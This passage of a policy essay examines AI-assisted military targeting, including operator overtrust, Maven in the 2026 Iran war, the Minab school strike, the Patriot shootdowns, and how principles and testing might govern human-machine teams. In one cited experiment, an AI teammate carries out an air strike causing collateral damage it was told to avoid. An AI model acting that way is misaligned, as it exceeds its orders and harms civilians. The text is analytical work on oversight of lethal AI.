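Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is a popular remedy, but it is not enough on its own. Holbrook's participants did this, and most still gave way. Stronger versions make people deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. If the munition circled before diving, it could show its crew the picture for a few seconds before adding the label and the score. Even if this changed no decisions,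 recording the crew's first answer would let the army count how often crews abandon a correct judgement after seeing the machine's answer.

Showing operators an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. Horowitz and Kahn's results may help explain why. They told participants that some AI aids had been extensively tested and that others were still in training. People with perfect practice scores followed the tested AI about 20% of the time and the one still in training 16%, while people with low scores followed both about equally. Warnings about a machine's limits may therefore be most useful to operators who could manage without it. The munition's crew would also need a way to act on a warning that the terrain is unfamiliar, such as sending the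 munition round again.

Dividing the work looks more promising. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three experiments gave them separate parts, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 data, teams that divided the work had better results relative to both people alone and whichever partner did better alone, but this is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The classifier could identify the type of vehicle while the crew checked only for people nearby, medical markings and signs of surrender, which the crew can do in four seconds and the classifier does not do.

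#### Distrust

Every remedy for overtrust risks causing the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Lyons and colleagues explain that people tend to expect more of machines than of other people and to forgive machines' errors less. A crew whose munition once hit an ambulance might reject the next ten targets it correctly nominates, leaving ten tanks free to fire on the crew's own side.

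Distrusting the machine can also get civilians killed. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it. A crew trained only to doubt its machine would be more likely to repeat that mistake, so training that includes planted machine errors also needs cases in which the machine is right and the crew's first impression is wrong.

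Trust is hard to rebuild after a serious failure. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI teammate carried out an air strike that caused extensive collateral damage, which it had been told to avoid. Neither an apology nor a denial restored people's trust. After engineers correct a munition, new test results would be a better reason to trust it again, provided the crew sees them and can tell which software version the munition is running.

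## How AI changes the work of a targeting organisation

The munition's crew can look at a picture of the target and stop the munition's dive. When the same classifier runs at a headquarters and artillery does the firing, a target nomination passes through half a dozen people, most of whom never see the picture. Any of them can refuse the target, but each knows little more about it than what the earlier people and software passed on.

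### From a picture to a strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs the tractor under its tarpaulin, and the headquarters classifier gives it a score of 0.91.

| Step | What happens | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An officer sends the drone over one wood | The woods that nobody photographed |
| Data | Software adds the position and any older reports about the place | The age of those reports, unless the display shows it |
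| Model | The classifier scores every vehicle | About 980 of 1,000 vehicles, including any tank it missed |
| Nomination | Software ranks the tractor among about 19 candidates and suggests a battery in range | The reasons for the ranking |
| Analyst | She compares the picture with the reports and writes "probable armoured vehicle" | Any doubts she doesn't write down |
| Legal adviser | He judges whether the target in the file is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable | Most of the pictures |
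| Commander | She approves or refuses the strike | The file, as the battery receives coordinates |
| Weapon | The gun crew fires | |

People make decisions at most of these steps, and months earlier others set the classifier's threshold and chose which databases the software would read. But the choices narrow as the process goes on, from the first officer, who could have sent the drone anywhere, to the commander, who can only approve or reject one entry on a list.

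The legal adviser can give correct advice based on a file whose facts are wrong. If the file describes an armoured vehicle alone in a field, a strike on it may well be lawful, and the adviser can't tell from the file that a farmer is involved.

Software now also does work that used to give people a chance to form their own view. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the JAIC, describes this change in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). In 2019 a model could count 20 people in a drone image. With language models, software can also detect that none of them were there the day before, describe the weapons near them, almost write the first draft of the intelligence report, and recommend which aircraft or guns should strike. An analyst who edits that draft starts from its conclusion, and the experiments on advice suggest she will tend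 to accept it when she is unsure.

Three checks give much less protection if they all depend on the same file. Suppose the analyst, the legal adviser and the commander would each catch 70% of the 9.9 wrong nominations in the earlier example. If they judge independently, about 0.3 get through (9.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the second and third reviewers see nothing the first did not, they may catch nothing more, and about 3 get through. Adding a reviewer with a new satellite picture would therefore give more protection than adding another who reads the same file.

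### Whether the chain is itself a weapon

The headquarters classifier is decision-support software, so Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of it. But such systems can influence thousands of attacks in one campaign, and an error in a database they share can affect any of those attacks.

The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

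CSIS argues that such software should be treated as part of a weapon because the directive defines autonomy by what a system can do without an operator, regardless of its hardware. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and decides when they strike could meet that definition, even if every drone it commands is simple. A review that examines only the drones would then miss the software, where the lethal decision is made.

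This argument is sound for software that acts without a person, but CSIS writes that the software will do so "soon". Pentagon officials say that human commanders still decide on strikes, so on their account Maven would not be an autonomous weapon even under the CSIS definition. The directive would need another category to cover software that only advises, with tests of what people do with its recommendations. The proposal would also cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might include a route planner. Three senior officials could not seriously review every program that fits that description.

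CSIS wants the United States to build this software faster, and points out that one strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine can take three to six people. It also wants systematic post-mission analysis of how the software behaved and where it failed, which would be useful whatever the directive calls the software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries into the Patriot air defence system's errors in Iraq found that many of the causes lay in the organisation around the weapon. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both its crew. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar, without killing anyone. On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

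The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

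Much of the trouble began before that minute. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. Their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but that its operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight and control. It also noted that with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 aircraft sorties, the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

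The human operator could have stopped the attack on the Tornado, but her display, training and missing radio equipment all made firing look like the right decision.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has publicly described using software to produce targets quickly, including a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel". Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the machine produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

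How people use these lists is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said the army relied on the list after a sample check found it about 90% accurate.

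The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

No outsider can settle this, because the officers were anonymous and the army has not published its records. But the two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of suspects, and officers under pressure can spend 20 seconds on an examination even when the rules require a thorough one. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would show much of what happened.

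If the accounts are right, a 20-second check that each target was male could do little about the errors. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 wrongly marked as militants. The check would catch a woman on the list but almost none of the wrongly marked men. One officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

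#### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The pace later slowed. Pentagon officials count 13,000 targets over 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes and 13 seconds.

These figures measure how often the forces struck, not how long anyone spent on a target. People work in parallel, so if 100 teams shared the first day's targets, each would have had 2 hours and 24 minutes per target. Much of the work also happened earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, describes officials developing targets in Iran over several years and reportedly adding hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

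The average does matter at any step that every target must pass through. If one commander approved all 1,000 targets that day, she had 86 seconds for each, however many analysts worked under her. If ten legal advisers were on duty around the clock and split the targets, they would have had 14 minutes and 24 seconds for each. To judge the checks, an outsider would need to know how many people worked at each step, how many targets each of them handled, when someone last verified each file, and whether one approval covered several targets. The Pentagon has not released this information.

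Early preparation can help because it gives people time to think. But a target file goes out of date, so someone has to check it again before the strike.

#### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, and Iranian state media had earlier reported higher figures.

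The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, located footage of a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, with smoke already rising near the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

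The best-supported explanation is that the targeting data was out of date. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite pictures show that walls separated the two by 2017. Officers at Central Command reportedly created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, according to which an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main database.

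Anonymous officials have added three other explanations, which could all be true together:

- **Commanders ignored warnings.** Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.
- **The people who would have checked were gone.** In Bloomberg's account, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.
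- **Staff relied too much on Maven.** Bloomberg also reported that Maven had cut hours of building and vetting target lists to minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven's role remains unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. That could be consistent with the account of officers creating the coordinates, since software can rank a site that people entered years ago. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion rather than a finding. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon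 has published no conclusion that blames AI.

An old database entry could have led to this strike without any AI. If the reports are right, the software contributed by making it possible to attack so many targets that people did not reopen the files, and some of them assumed the software was checking the files for them. The remedy depends on whether commanders saw the warnings. If they did and went ahead, a better warning on the screen might not have changed the outcome.

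The investigation could answer that, but its findings are still secret. According to Cohen, two initial assessments pointed to the United States within a week. A third, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, while a US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace the third assessment. The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers.

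In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had released nothing, according to O'Connor.

Others have already drawn legal conclusions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The duty to verify a target applies whether the mistake began with a person or a program.

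### What happens when targets become cheap

Software that makes targets easier to find also changes which ones are worth attacking. An army whose analysts need several weeks to identify one militant will probably look for commanders. If software can produce a list with almost no effort, the army can also pursue the lowest ranks, as the officers in Abraham's report described. A longer list need not contain a larger share of errors, but the lower-ranking militants on it are likely to matter less militarily, so the same civilian harm is harder to justify.

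Each check also gets shorter unless the staff grows with the list. Suppose ten analysts have 120 working hours a day between them. They can spend three hours on each of 40 nominations, enough to request a new picture and argue about it, but only 18 minutes on each of 400. With so little time, they stop trying to establish what the building is and instead look for a reason not to strike it. They can still check that the file is complete and consistent, but they will rarely find out that it is wrong.

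Commanders have a reason to value speed, because they can count strikes every evening but need weeks of review to count the mistaken ones. Harper reported that at a September 2026 conference, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, presented the 13,000 targets in 38 days as an achievement of "using AI at scale". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reported that Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, saw a related pressure on commanders to create targets more quickly.

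Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Minab, the agency that kept the record, the officers who used it, the company that made the software and the commander who approved the strike could each blame someone else. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that existing law prevents a gap in responsibility, because states are responsible for what their forces do and commanders for what they order or fail to prevent. She would focus on the predictable systems, training and discipline that a commander needs before relying on AI.

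That is convincing for the state, which remains responsible even if its data was old. It is harder to apply to individuals. A commander can learn how one classifier behaves, but a targeting chain combines several programs with databases that other agencies maintain, and perhaps nobody knows how the whole chain will behave. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and each person in the chain may honestly have believed the file.

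### Using the software to check targets

The same software can make targeting more careful. People miss a great deal because, as Allen told Good Morning America, the department collects more data than it has "trained eyeballs" to look at. A program that compared each site with last week's satellite picture could have flagged that a supposedly military building had a football pitch and playground markings. Connecting separate systems could also have delivered the analyst's 2019 note to the officers who needed it.

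Central Command has since made dozens of changes to the Maven software with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who dismisses a flag leaves the same error for the next user. There are no public figures on how many bad targets the changes have caught.

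Evidence on accuracy is limited and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure was below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so those numbers are weak evidence of how the system performs in 2026. They also compare how well software and people identify objects in images, while the error in Minab was reportedly in a database.

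AI could save a targeting organisation a lot of staff time. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven could match, with about 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If an army kept even 200 of those people and produced the same number of targets, 180 of them could look for reasons not to strike. The army could also use the saving to produce more targets, or to cut staff, as the Pentagon did with its civilian-harm teams.

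Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing work can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

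## Whether principles for the system can govern the team

When a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the software had followed its classification rules and the operator could have stopped the attack. Both men in the aircraft died anyway. Failures like this support an argument that responsible-AI principles apply to the wrong thing, because governments write them for a machine and then give the machine to a team. The argument has four steps:

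1. Explainability, reliability and governability mostly describe properties of a machine.
2. Whom an attack harms, and whether it is lawful, depend on what the machine and people do together.
3. The properties of the machine and of the people, taken separately, do not fix how they behave together.
4. A weapon can therefore meet every principle while the team that uses it fails.

### Three principles met, one tractor hit

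Suppose an army buys the loitering munition under a specification that sets demanding requirements for all three principles. A crew uses it for three months and never sees it choose a wrong target. Then, at minute 31 of a flight, it selects a tractor under a tarpaulin, with a pole sticking out in front, and dives. The display reads "armoured vehicle, 0.91", and the heat map is brightest on the pole. The operator looks up from her map and has about four seconds to decide whether to stop the dive. She lets it continue because the pole looks like a gun barrel, the heat map draws her eye to it, and she has never seen the munition choose a wrong target.

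Investigators then check the weapon against the principles:

| Principle | What the investigators find |
|---|---|
| Explainability | The log is complete, the stored picture scores 0.91 again, and the heat map is accurate: the classifier did rely on the pole |
| Reliability | The software passed 299 trials in a row in this kind of terrain, which supports a success rate of at least 99% and leaves room for an error like this one |
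| Governability | The radio link was up, and an order to break off would have worked |

One wrong attack is weak evidence, since a weapon that is right 99% of the time will sometimes be wrong. The rate of wrong attacks over many attacks is better evidence. In the earlier example with 10 lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles, the same munition made about one wrong attack with an attentive crew and seven with a deferential one, yet the investigators' table could be identical for both crews.

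Testing the crew separately would not solve this. Suppose testers show the crew the 990 civilian vehicles without the munition's labels, and the crew mistakes 10% of them, or 99, for armoured vehicles. The classifier mistakes 1%, or 9.9. A wrong attack goes ahead only if both are wrong about the same vehicle. If their errors are independent, that happens about once (9.9 × 0.1). But if poles and tarpaulins fool both, the crew could make all 9.9 of the classifier's mistakes too and stop none of the attacks, whereas it would stop every one if different things fool them. The same two test scores are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about ten wrong attacks, even before allowing for the label's influence on the crew.

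Civil aviation has had the same problem. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. When its angle to the airflow became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

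The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification covered. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as software, although in practice it works as a combination of people, software and hardware, and no certificate covers how they interact. That interaction was only one of several causes, which included the crew's poor training and communication. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

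### When one principle works against another

The experiments on operators suggested that a more reliable classifier can make its crew less watchful, and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In both cases, engineers have improved the weapon according to one principle but made it harder to govern, and a test of the machine alone would show only the improvement.

The updates that keep a weapon reliable can also leave its crew understanding it less well. Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, cites a suggestion that drone systems need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and expects AI systems to need them more often. Even at the rate suggested for drones, a crew would receive four to nine versions a year. Each update helps the classifier keep up with the enemy, but can make the crew's knowledge of its weaknesses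 outdated. If an army updated less often, its crews would know their classifier well, but the enemy might come to know it well too.

Better definitions can resolve some conflicts. A munition that breaks off whenever a person appears near its target will complete fewer attacks than one without that safeguard. Wood (2026) argues from such cases in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that it makes no sense to rank weapons on a single scale of trustworthiness. But the safeguard makes the munition less reliable only if the army counts every aborted attack as a failure, and the specification could instead count breaking off near civilians as a success.

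### Effects that build up over years

A review before fielding assesses a weapon and perhaps its newly trained crew, but some effects on people take years to appear. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor the aircraft more than they fly it. Elish reports the suggestion that lost skill was a main reason they failed to carry out a basic recovery.

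Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, is more concerned about moral judgement. She argues that operators become part of a system whose speed and displays shape what they notice and which choices they consider. She therefore rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool and its user stays in charge. Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she argues that moral control of a lethal act requires operators to see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the outcome, and make their own decision, free of undue influence. People working with fast machines tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which leads them to overlook missing evidence and play down doubt. By Schwarz's standard, the operator who had four seconds to judge a tractor barely had moral control.

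In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) compare autonomous weapons with earlier systematic killing and argue that such weapons erode moral agency and encourage people to value their targets less. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) explains the danger using Kelman's concepts of routinisation and dehumanisation.

These are arguments from philosophy and history, and nobody has measured such a decline in the crews of autonomous weapons. Some evidence from remotely piloted drones suggests the opposite. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, notes that long surveillance often leaves drone operators feeling close to the people they watch and distressed by what they see. But a crew that sees each target for a few seconds lacks that exposure, so the drone evidence is only weak reassurance about the munition. Filler also warns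 of moral deskilling.

#### What counts as enough control

The standard itself may also drift. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, distinguishes written commitments from social norms, the mostly unspoken understandings of what is appropriate. She traces how militaries have designed and used air defences, loitering munitions and decision-support systems. Since the 1960s, designers of air defence systems, which an estimated 89 states operate, have moved more of the work to machines and left operators with little to do until they must suddenly decide within seconds. Bode concludes that states have come to accept this reduced control as appropriate, although nobody chose it deliberately.

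If she is right, the principles have a serious weakness. American policy requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement. If officials define "appropriate" by current practice, current practice will always meet the requirement, and so will a new weapon that leaves its crew slightly less time than the last one.

Bode's evidence comes from public sources and shows what militaries built and used more clearly than what their officials think acceptable. There has also been resistance, as when the Pentagon's advisers called for more operator control after the Patriot shootdowns. The maker of the Kargu-2 once advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", but after the UN panel's report on Libya it insisted that an operator performs every mission, presumably because it expected autonomy to look bad. The new wording did not change the weapon, so the social norm may restrain advertising more than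 design.

### Who answers for the tractor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Nobody can punish a machine, and it seems unfair to blame a programmer or commander for something they could not predict or control. Schieman replies that many people may share the blame for what machines do on their behalf. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also describes collective responsibility as a potentially helpful answer.

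Filler goes further and argues that any gap comes from an institution's choices, deliberate or negligent. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, and Filler would apply the same rule to a commander who delegates an attack to a machine. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability, the requirement that a person answer for what happened. Good logs help investigators hold someone to account, but they don't establish who that should be.

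Chris Jenks explains in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* that a commander becomes criminally liable if she knew or should have known that a weapon's use would break the law and failed to intervene; being in command is not enough. The Defense Innovation Board assumed that commanders would make an informed choice to use AI. Jenks doubts that all of them can, especially if the weapon learns new targets after its review and if others set its risk tolerance before they received it. He would extend liability to testers and buyers who should have foreseen an error and did nothing.

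Jenks also compares a human crew and an AI-enabled weapon that both mistake a school for a command post. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error, nobody is criminally liable in either case, and he asks why people find this harder to accept when AI is involved. His comparison shows that it is normal in war for some harm to have no culprit. It is less convincing when the error repeats, because an error that has already happened once is foreseeable.

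Elish identifies almost the opposite danger, that responsibility falls on the wrong person. She calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a police chief said early on that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off.

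Operators don't take the blame after every accident. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer was blamed. The public learned about the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found a software error. Elish therefore expects operators to take the most blame soon after a highly publicised accident. She relies on a few well-known cases, which can't show how often operators are blamed.

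Better logs could make this worse for the munition's operator. They would record, to a fraction of a second, when she saw the tractor, and that she gave no order. They probably wouldn't include the meeting where someone lowered the score threshold or decided that four seconds was enough. To meet the traceability principle fairly, an army would have to document those decisions as carefully as her actions.

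### The defence of the principles

The published lists cover people as well as systems. Under the American principle "Responsible", people are to exercise judgement and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment, use and outcomes. NATO's list covers human-machine interaction, and Directive 3000.09 covers operators' controls. *The UK's AI Principles*, a commentary on the British list, says traceability should lead back to responsible individuals or teams.

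Principles are also meant to be general, with more detailed rules added later. The CNAS paper on combat use, for example, proposed seven more principles to complement the directive and the existing list. A programme office is free to define "the system" as the munition and its crew together. Reliability would then be the share of the team's attacks that hit lawful targets, and governability the share of wrong attacks that the team stops. Explainability would include whether investigators could find out why the crew let the munition continue its dive.

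This defence refutes the claim that principles for AI can never govern a team, but it works only if someone writes the crew into the requirements and tests. The principles permit this but do not clearly require it. The principle of responsibility doesn't solve the problem either, since it identifies who must answer for the tractor but doesn't give her more than four seconds. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, calls this "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so.

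The four-step argument therefore needs two corrections. First, the wording on explainability, reliability and governability mostly describes machines, but the full lists of principles do not. Second, measuring properties separately fails to predict the team's behaviour, but someone who also knew how the crew reacts to each display could predict much of it. The conclusion still holds for the tests that programmes usually run, since a weapon can pass them all and belong to a team that often hits the wrong vehicle.

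### What it would take to govern the team

#### Testing the crew with the weapon

A team-level requirement might state that trained crews, using the real display under the real time limit, must stop at least 90% of the wrong attacks planted in a test and allow at least 80% of the correct ones. The second threshold prevents a crew from passing by rejecting every attack.

Testers would need many crews as well as many trials, because one crew's results resemble each other. Suppose they plant 300 errors, the crews catch every one, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1. With ten crews facing 30 errors each, the testers divide 300 by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, to get the equivalent of 77 independent trials, enough to claim a 96% success rate. With 60 crews facing five errors each, they divide by 1.4 and get 214, enough to claim nearly 99%.

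The test should also include boredom. If each planted error comes somewhere in an otherwise uneventful 40-minute flight, 300 errors take 200 hours. A simulator makes that practical once, but repeating it for four to nine software versions a year would take 800 to 1,800 hours. A programme office could run the full test yearly and a shorter one after each update, though this would miss some changes.

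Testing only helps if a bad result can keep the weapon out of use. Schwarz wants procedures that allow this and more attention to when militaries should not use AI at all. Bode argues in the ERC's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that designers and testers must settle how people will understand and question a system's output before the system enters service, because there are limits to what anyone can change afterwards.

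#### Limits on tempo and on weapons per operator

In the US Army's Project Convergence in 2020, AI and new networks cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to Jenks. An army that wants people to check targets must give up some of that speed.

The time budget for a dive suggests one limit on how many munitions an operator should supervise. If ten munitions dive at random moments over 40 minutes, there is a 23% chance that two dives will start too close together for one operator to check both. The chance is about 6% with five munitions and about 3.5% with four. A programme office that would accept a 5% chance should give each operator no more than four munitions, and fewer if the munitions are likely to find the same column.

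Engineers could also make the munitions dive one at a time, each waiting until the operator has dealt with the one before. If ten found a column together, the last would start its dive 63 seconds after the first, and some targets would escape. The queue would need either a working link or a fixed order that the munitions could follow without a link.

At a headquarters, the equivalent is a minimum time for each target. If each nomination had to take at least an hour, the ten analysts in the earlier example could handle at most 120 a day, however many the software produced. Commanders will object that the enemy has no such limit. Filler adds that refusing AI can also be wrong, if using it would have spared civilians or protected friendly forces. A limit is therefore easier to justify for planned strikes on buildings than for defence against incoming missiles.

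#### Counting how often operators overrule the machine

An army can record rejections cheaply, and a crew that never rejects anything deserves a closer look. But the rate alone is a poor measure of how well a crew checks. The table applies the invented crews from the earlier example to two places:

| Crew | Nominations rejected, 10 targets in 1,000 vehicles | Nominations rejected, 500 targets in 1,000 vehicles |
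|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 18% | 5% |
| Attentive | 56% | 21% |
| Distrustful | 90% | 90% |

A deferential crew in the first of these places and an attentive crew in the second reject nominations at almost the same rate. To tell them apart, the army must know which nominations were wrong, either by planting errors or by checking after the strike. Setting a target for the rejection rate would be worse still, because crews could meet it by rejecting nominations at random.

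Bode's proposals, from her AutoPractices project, would make such records more useful. She wants people who use a system to be able to check its output against other sources, challenge it, and pass their concerns to the people who designed and tested it. A crew that rejected a vehicle would ideally learn later what the vehicle was. Written records would carry warnings along the chain of command. She acknowledges that all this depends on an organisation that welcomes criticism.

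#### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 as the basis for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Unlike the three principles, the phrase centres on the relation between people and the weapon. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Neither phrase specifies anything a programme office could measure.

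Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would make the idea specific with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. The "then" part states what kind of shared control the law should require so that people can act as a fail-safe, remain accountable and exercise moral agency. For the munition, one rule might be that if civilians live in the square, the crew must approve every attack and the munition must return when it loses contact. Over an empty front line, limits on time and area might be enough. Someone would still have to decide which places count as empty and who checks.

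Bode recommends starting with the purpose of human control. States have variously wanted it to keep someone accountable, correct errors, provide an emergency stop, slow decisions down or protect human dignity. An operator with four seconds to act might manage an emergency stop, but someone earlier in the process would have to serve most of the other purposes.

Wood rejects versions of the idea that require live supervision, which he regards as disguised bans. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. If he can set the thermostat only in the morning and forgets that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room, it is still under his control and the mistake is his. Likewise, a crew that sets suitable limits before launch uses the munition to extend its own will, even if nobody can recall it.

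The thermostat comparison works well for the limits on time and area, which the crew understands completely, but less well for the choice of target. A crew that chooses "armoured vehicles" does not know that the classifier will include a tractor with a pole, so it understands its setting less well than a thermostat's owner understands 72 degrees. For Wood's kind of control to be meaningful, the crew would need good evidence about which vehicles the munition attacks in that terrain.

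#### Operators as handlers

Wood's own answer to that problem is familiarity. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he proposes that people who work with opaque AI think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. *Principles into Practice* recounts that the ethicist Deane Baker had already compared the operator of an autonomous weapon to a dog owner, who remains accountable if the dog attacks someone. Wood applies the comparison to how teams are built.

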